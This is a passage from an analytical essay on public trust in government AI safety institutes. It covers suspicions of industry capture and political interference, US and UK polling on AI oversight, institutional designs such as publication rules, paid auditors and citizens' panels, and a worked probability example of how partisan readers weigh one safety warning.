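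Critics have also based the same suspicion on people's careers and funding. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) focuses on Jason Matheny, an adviser in the Biden White House. He and staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed policies that Anthropic supported. But Matheny left the White House in June 2022, more than a year before the institute existed. The article shows a motive and an opportunity but not the deliberate pressure that Carpenter and Moss require for capture, since people can agree with a company without acting for it.

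A closer case arose in March 2024, when the news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. They thought his links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk, might compromise NIST's objectivity. The staff were anonymous, and it is unclear how many objected. Christiano got the job and was still the institute's head of AI safety in 2026. Transformer's article about the institute discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation closely linked to effective altruism. Readers who distrust people who warn about AI risk could dismiss the article for that reason, though its main claims match other reports.

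Burns's four days gave each group a reason for its suspicion. Putting a researcher from Anthropic in charge of testing Anthropic's models looked like industry capture. His interest in AI safety confirmed the fears of people who suspect the alarm-raisers, and his removal confirmed the fears of people who suspect the White House. Most food or nuclear regulators face suspicion from fewer groups at once. An AI company may profit from a reassurance, which helps it sell a product, or from a warning, which may bring rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Someone who wants to dismiss an institute's finding can therefore suggest a motive for it, whatever the finding is.

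### What kinds of overseer people would trust with AI

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. A similar share, 59%, had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

Trust in US regulation of AI differs by party, as trust in other agencies does. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked about 3,600 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI well. Overall 44% did and 47% did not, but 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. The two surveys used different questions, so they can't show how far either party moved when the president changed. The 18-point gap is much smaller than the gap of almost 90 points in Gallup's figures for trust in the executive branch, so opinions about AI may not yet be firmly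 divided by party.

Republicans and Democrats agree much more about wanting rules for AI. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. Given a choice, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, including large majorities of both parties.

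The same survey asked who should test AI systems for safety. Independent experts were chosen by 72%, the government by about half, and the companies by fewer. People could pick more than one tester, so many wanted experts and officials to share the work. The survey did not ask who should pay the experts or what would make them independent. A Republican might not see an expert as independent if they had taken money from an AI safety charity, and a Democrat might feel the same about one picked by the White House.

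People become more open to a government body after hearing the arguments. In early 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave more than 3,000 Americans a short briefing on several AI policies, with arguments for and against each. Roughly three-quarters then supported a new federal agency for AI, including about two-thirds of Republicans, although a Democrat was president. People who support an agency in principle may still doubt what it announces, and few voters receive such a briefing.

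People in Britain seem to want an overseer with more power than their AI safety institute has. In a late 2024 survey of about 3,500 people for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or a regulator could stop the use of a harmful AI product.

None of these surveys asked about the American or British institute by name, and most people have probably never heard of either. A better test would copy the citrus experiment by giving Democrats and Republicans the same AI safety finding and varying the body and the president it is attributed to.

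### Designs and the suspicions they answer

No single design addresses every suspicion. Some designs in the table protect an institute from politicians by giving work to private organisations, but those organisations may then depend on AI companies.

| Design | Suspicion it answers best | Main cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Party in power | Slow to pass; the president can still replace the director | Moderate for survival, weak for trust |
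| Fixed publication rules | Party in power, AI companies | Companies may stop sharing models | Moderate, from other agencies |
| Party-balanced board | Party in power | Deadlock and party labels | Weak |
| Independent verification organisations | Party in power | Auditors depend on the companies they audit | Weak, with a bad precedent in credit ratings |
| Clearing house that pays evaluators | AI companies | Needs compulsory fees and an honest assigner | Strong for honest audits, untested for public trust |
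| Embedded outside assessors | AI companies | Assessors may grow close to their hosts | Mixed |
| Citizens' panels | Insiders and advocates of every kind | Members can't check technical findings | Mixed |

The House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would put the institute into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current budget. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment raising that to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reports that the bill also orders a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

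A statute would make the institute harder to close or rename, but it would not stop a president from choosing a compliant director. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may not be able to do much to prevent that. Britain's institute has survived a change of government without a statute, which suggests that support from both parties matters more than the law. The committee's unanimous vote is an encouraging sign of that support.

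**Fixed publication rules.** An institute could promise to publish a summary of every test within a set time, whatever the result. It could withhold details that would help an attacker, but it would have to say so and name who decided. Someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, could check the decision, and the exception could expire after a year. Software security researchers already work to similar deadlines. Google's Project Zero gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

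The current American arrangement is much looser, because one intelligence chief decides what developers and researchers may learn. A fixed rule would help counter the suspicion that officials bury bad news about companies they like. It would also help counter the suspicion that they are alarmist, because readers could count the models the institute had passed as well as those it had warned about. The Danish experiment on regulators' failures suggests that declining to comment reduces trust somewhat, though it did not involve security secrets. The main risk is that companies that share models voluntarily will stop if they expect an embarrassing report. A legal duty to submit models for testing would remove that risk.

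**A party-balanced board** would do the most good with a narrow job, such as approving test methods and deciding what to withhold. If members from both parties signed a warning, neither party could easily call it the other's work. The usual drawbacks are deadlock and seats that a president leaves empty. A danger specific to AI is that giving the parties official seats might encourage them to take opposite positions on safety, where they have not yet divided neatly. Budd and Khanna, for example, are on the same side about publication.

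**Independent verification organisations.** A draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would require companies that build the most advanced models to hire a private auditor licensed and supervised by the institute. The companies would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed competing private regulators licensed by government. Clark's involvement will not reassure people who already suspect Anthropic.

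If private auditors tested AI models, a White House that wanted to hide a result would have to pressure several firms instead of one small office. But if AI companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before 2008. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, won business from its two larger rivals, the rivals' ratings became more generous and less informative. Competition could make AI auditors more lenient too, unless the institute punishes those that are.

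**A clearing house that pays evaluators.** Companies would pay into a common fund, and a neutral office would assign the evaluators and pay them a fixed fee. This design has the best evidence of any, though the evidence comes from factories. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired their own auditors. In the treatment group, a central pool paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

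The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how well random assignment would work without the rechecks. It also measured whether the audits were honest, not whether the public believed them. Anyone can check a chimney reading with a second instrument, but experts still argue about how to measure whether an AI model is dangerous. There may also be too few competent evaluators for random assignment to mean much.

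AI companies have shown more interest in an industry body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House's plan may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security. Such a body would be well funded and would know the technology, but it would confirm the suspicions of people who fear industry capture. FINRA gives public members more board seats than industry members and answers to a government regulator, and an AI version would need at least those safeguards.

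**Embedded outside assessors** would work inside an AI company, as federal inspectors do at every American nuclear plant. They could see internal tests and talk to staff, so the company would find it harder to show them only what it chose. That answers the suspicion that companies control the information any institute depends on.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so many problems before the financial crisis. He found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks where they worked. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, and AI assessors would need a similar rule. They would also need a contract that lets them publish without the company's approval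 and a guarantee that the company can't end their access after a bad report.

**Citizens' panels.** Ordinary people can't test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but they can help decide how much risk is acceptable, a political question that experts have no special right to settle. In a very small British trial in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 randomly chosen people to follow the debates around Sunak's AI summit and make recommendations. A panel that set an institute's warning threshold in advance could answer the charge that insiders move it to suit themselves. But people tend to prefer panels made up of rival interests, and a government that ignores a citizens' panel can lose trust.

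### One warning, two audiences

Suppose CAISI announces that a new AI model can break into hospital computer systems. The company that made the model has quarrelled publicly with the White House. As in the food agency example, a supporter and an opponent of the president both start by assuming a 20% chance of danger and an honest institute that warns about 90% of real dangers and 10% of harmless cases.

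The supporter has no reason to suspect the institute, so the warning raises his estimate to 69%. The opponent thinks there is a 50% chance that the White House wanted to punish the company and would have ordered a warning whatever the tests showed, so her estimate rises only to 30%.

If the company is instead a friend of the White House, the opponent assumes that a politically controlled institute would have kept quiet, so she takes the warning seriously and reaches at least 69%. The supporter wonders why a friendly administration would embarrass an ally, and he may suspect that staff from the AI safety movement are exaggerating again. If he gives that a 50% chance, he ends up at 30%. The institute ran the same tests and wrote the same words in both cases, but the two readers' conclusions are reversed.

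A fixed publication schedule would help a little. The opponent would know that the institute had to report on this model by this date, so the timing could not be a punishment. If that cut her suspicion from 50% to 20%, her estimate in the first case would rise from 30% to 45%. She would still be much less worried than the supporter, because even a modest chance that the warning was automatic makes it much weaker evidence.

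Confirmation from a second institute would do more. Suppose the British institute runs its own tests and is as accurate as an honest CAISSI, and neither reader can see any stake it has in an American quarrel. If it issues the same warning, the opponent moves from 30% to 80% and the supporter from 69% to 95%, which narrows the gap between them from 39 points to 16. Adding the publication schedule would bring the opponent to 88%.

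This works only if the second set of tests is separate. If the British team only reviewed American data, or tested the model jointly with CAISI, it could repeat the same mistake, and the opponent would be right to change their view much less. Joint assessments such as the one on Kimi K3 save money and share expertise, but they lose some of the benefit of separate testing. A reader who thinks the AI safety movement has influenced both institutes would also discount the British result.

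Whether outsiders can check an institute's warning also depends on its subject. A hospital's security team can check a software flaw once the institute tells them where it is, and the institute can publish the details after the repair. But nobody should publish evidence that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, so the public has only the institute's word for the kind of warning where a security exception is most justified.

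Legislatures face a similar problem with spy agencies. In the United States, committees with members from both parties read secret intelligence and can say in public whether an official summary is fair. An AI institute could let a few cleared reviewers from each party, and perhaps one from an allied government, read its full report before it issued a warning. The reviewers would publish a single sentence saying whether the evidence supported the warning. The president's opponent could then rely on a reviewer from her own party who had read the evidence she couldn't see.
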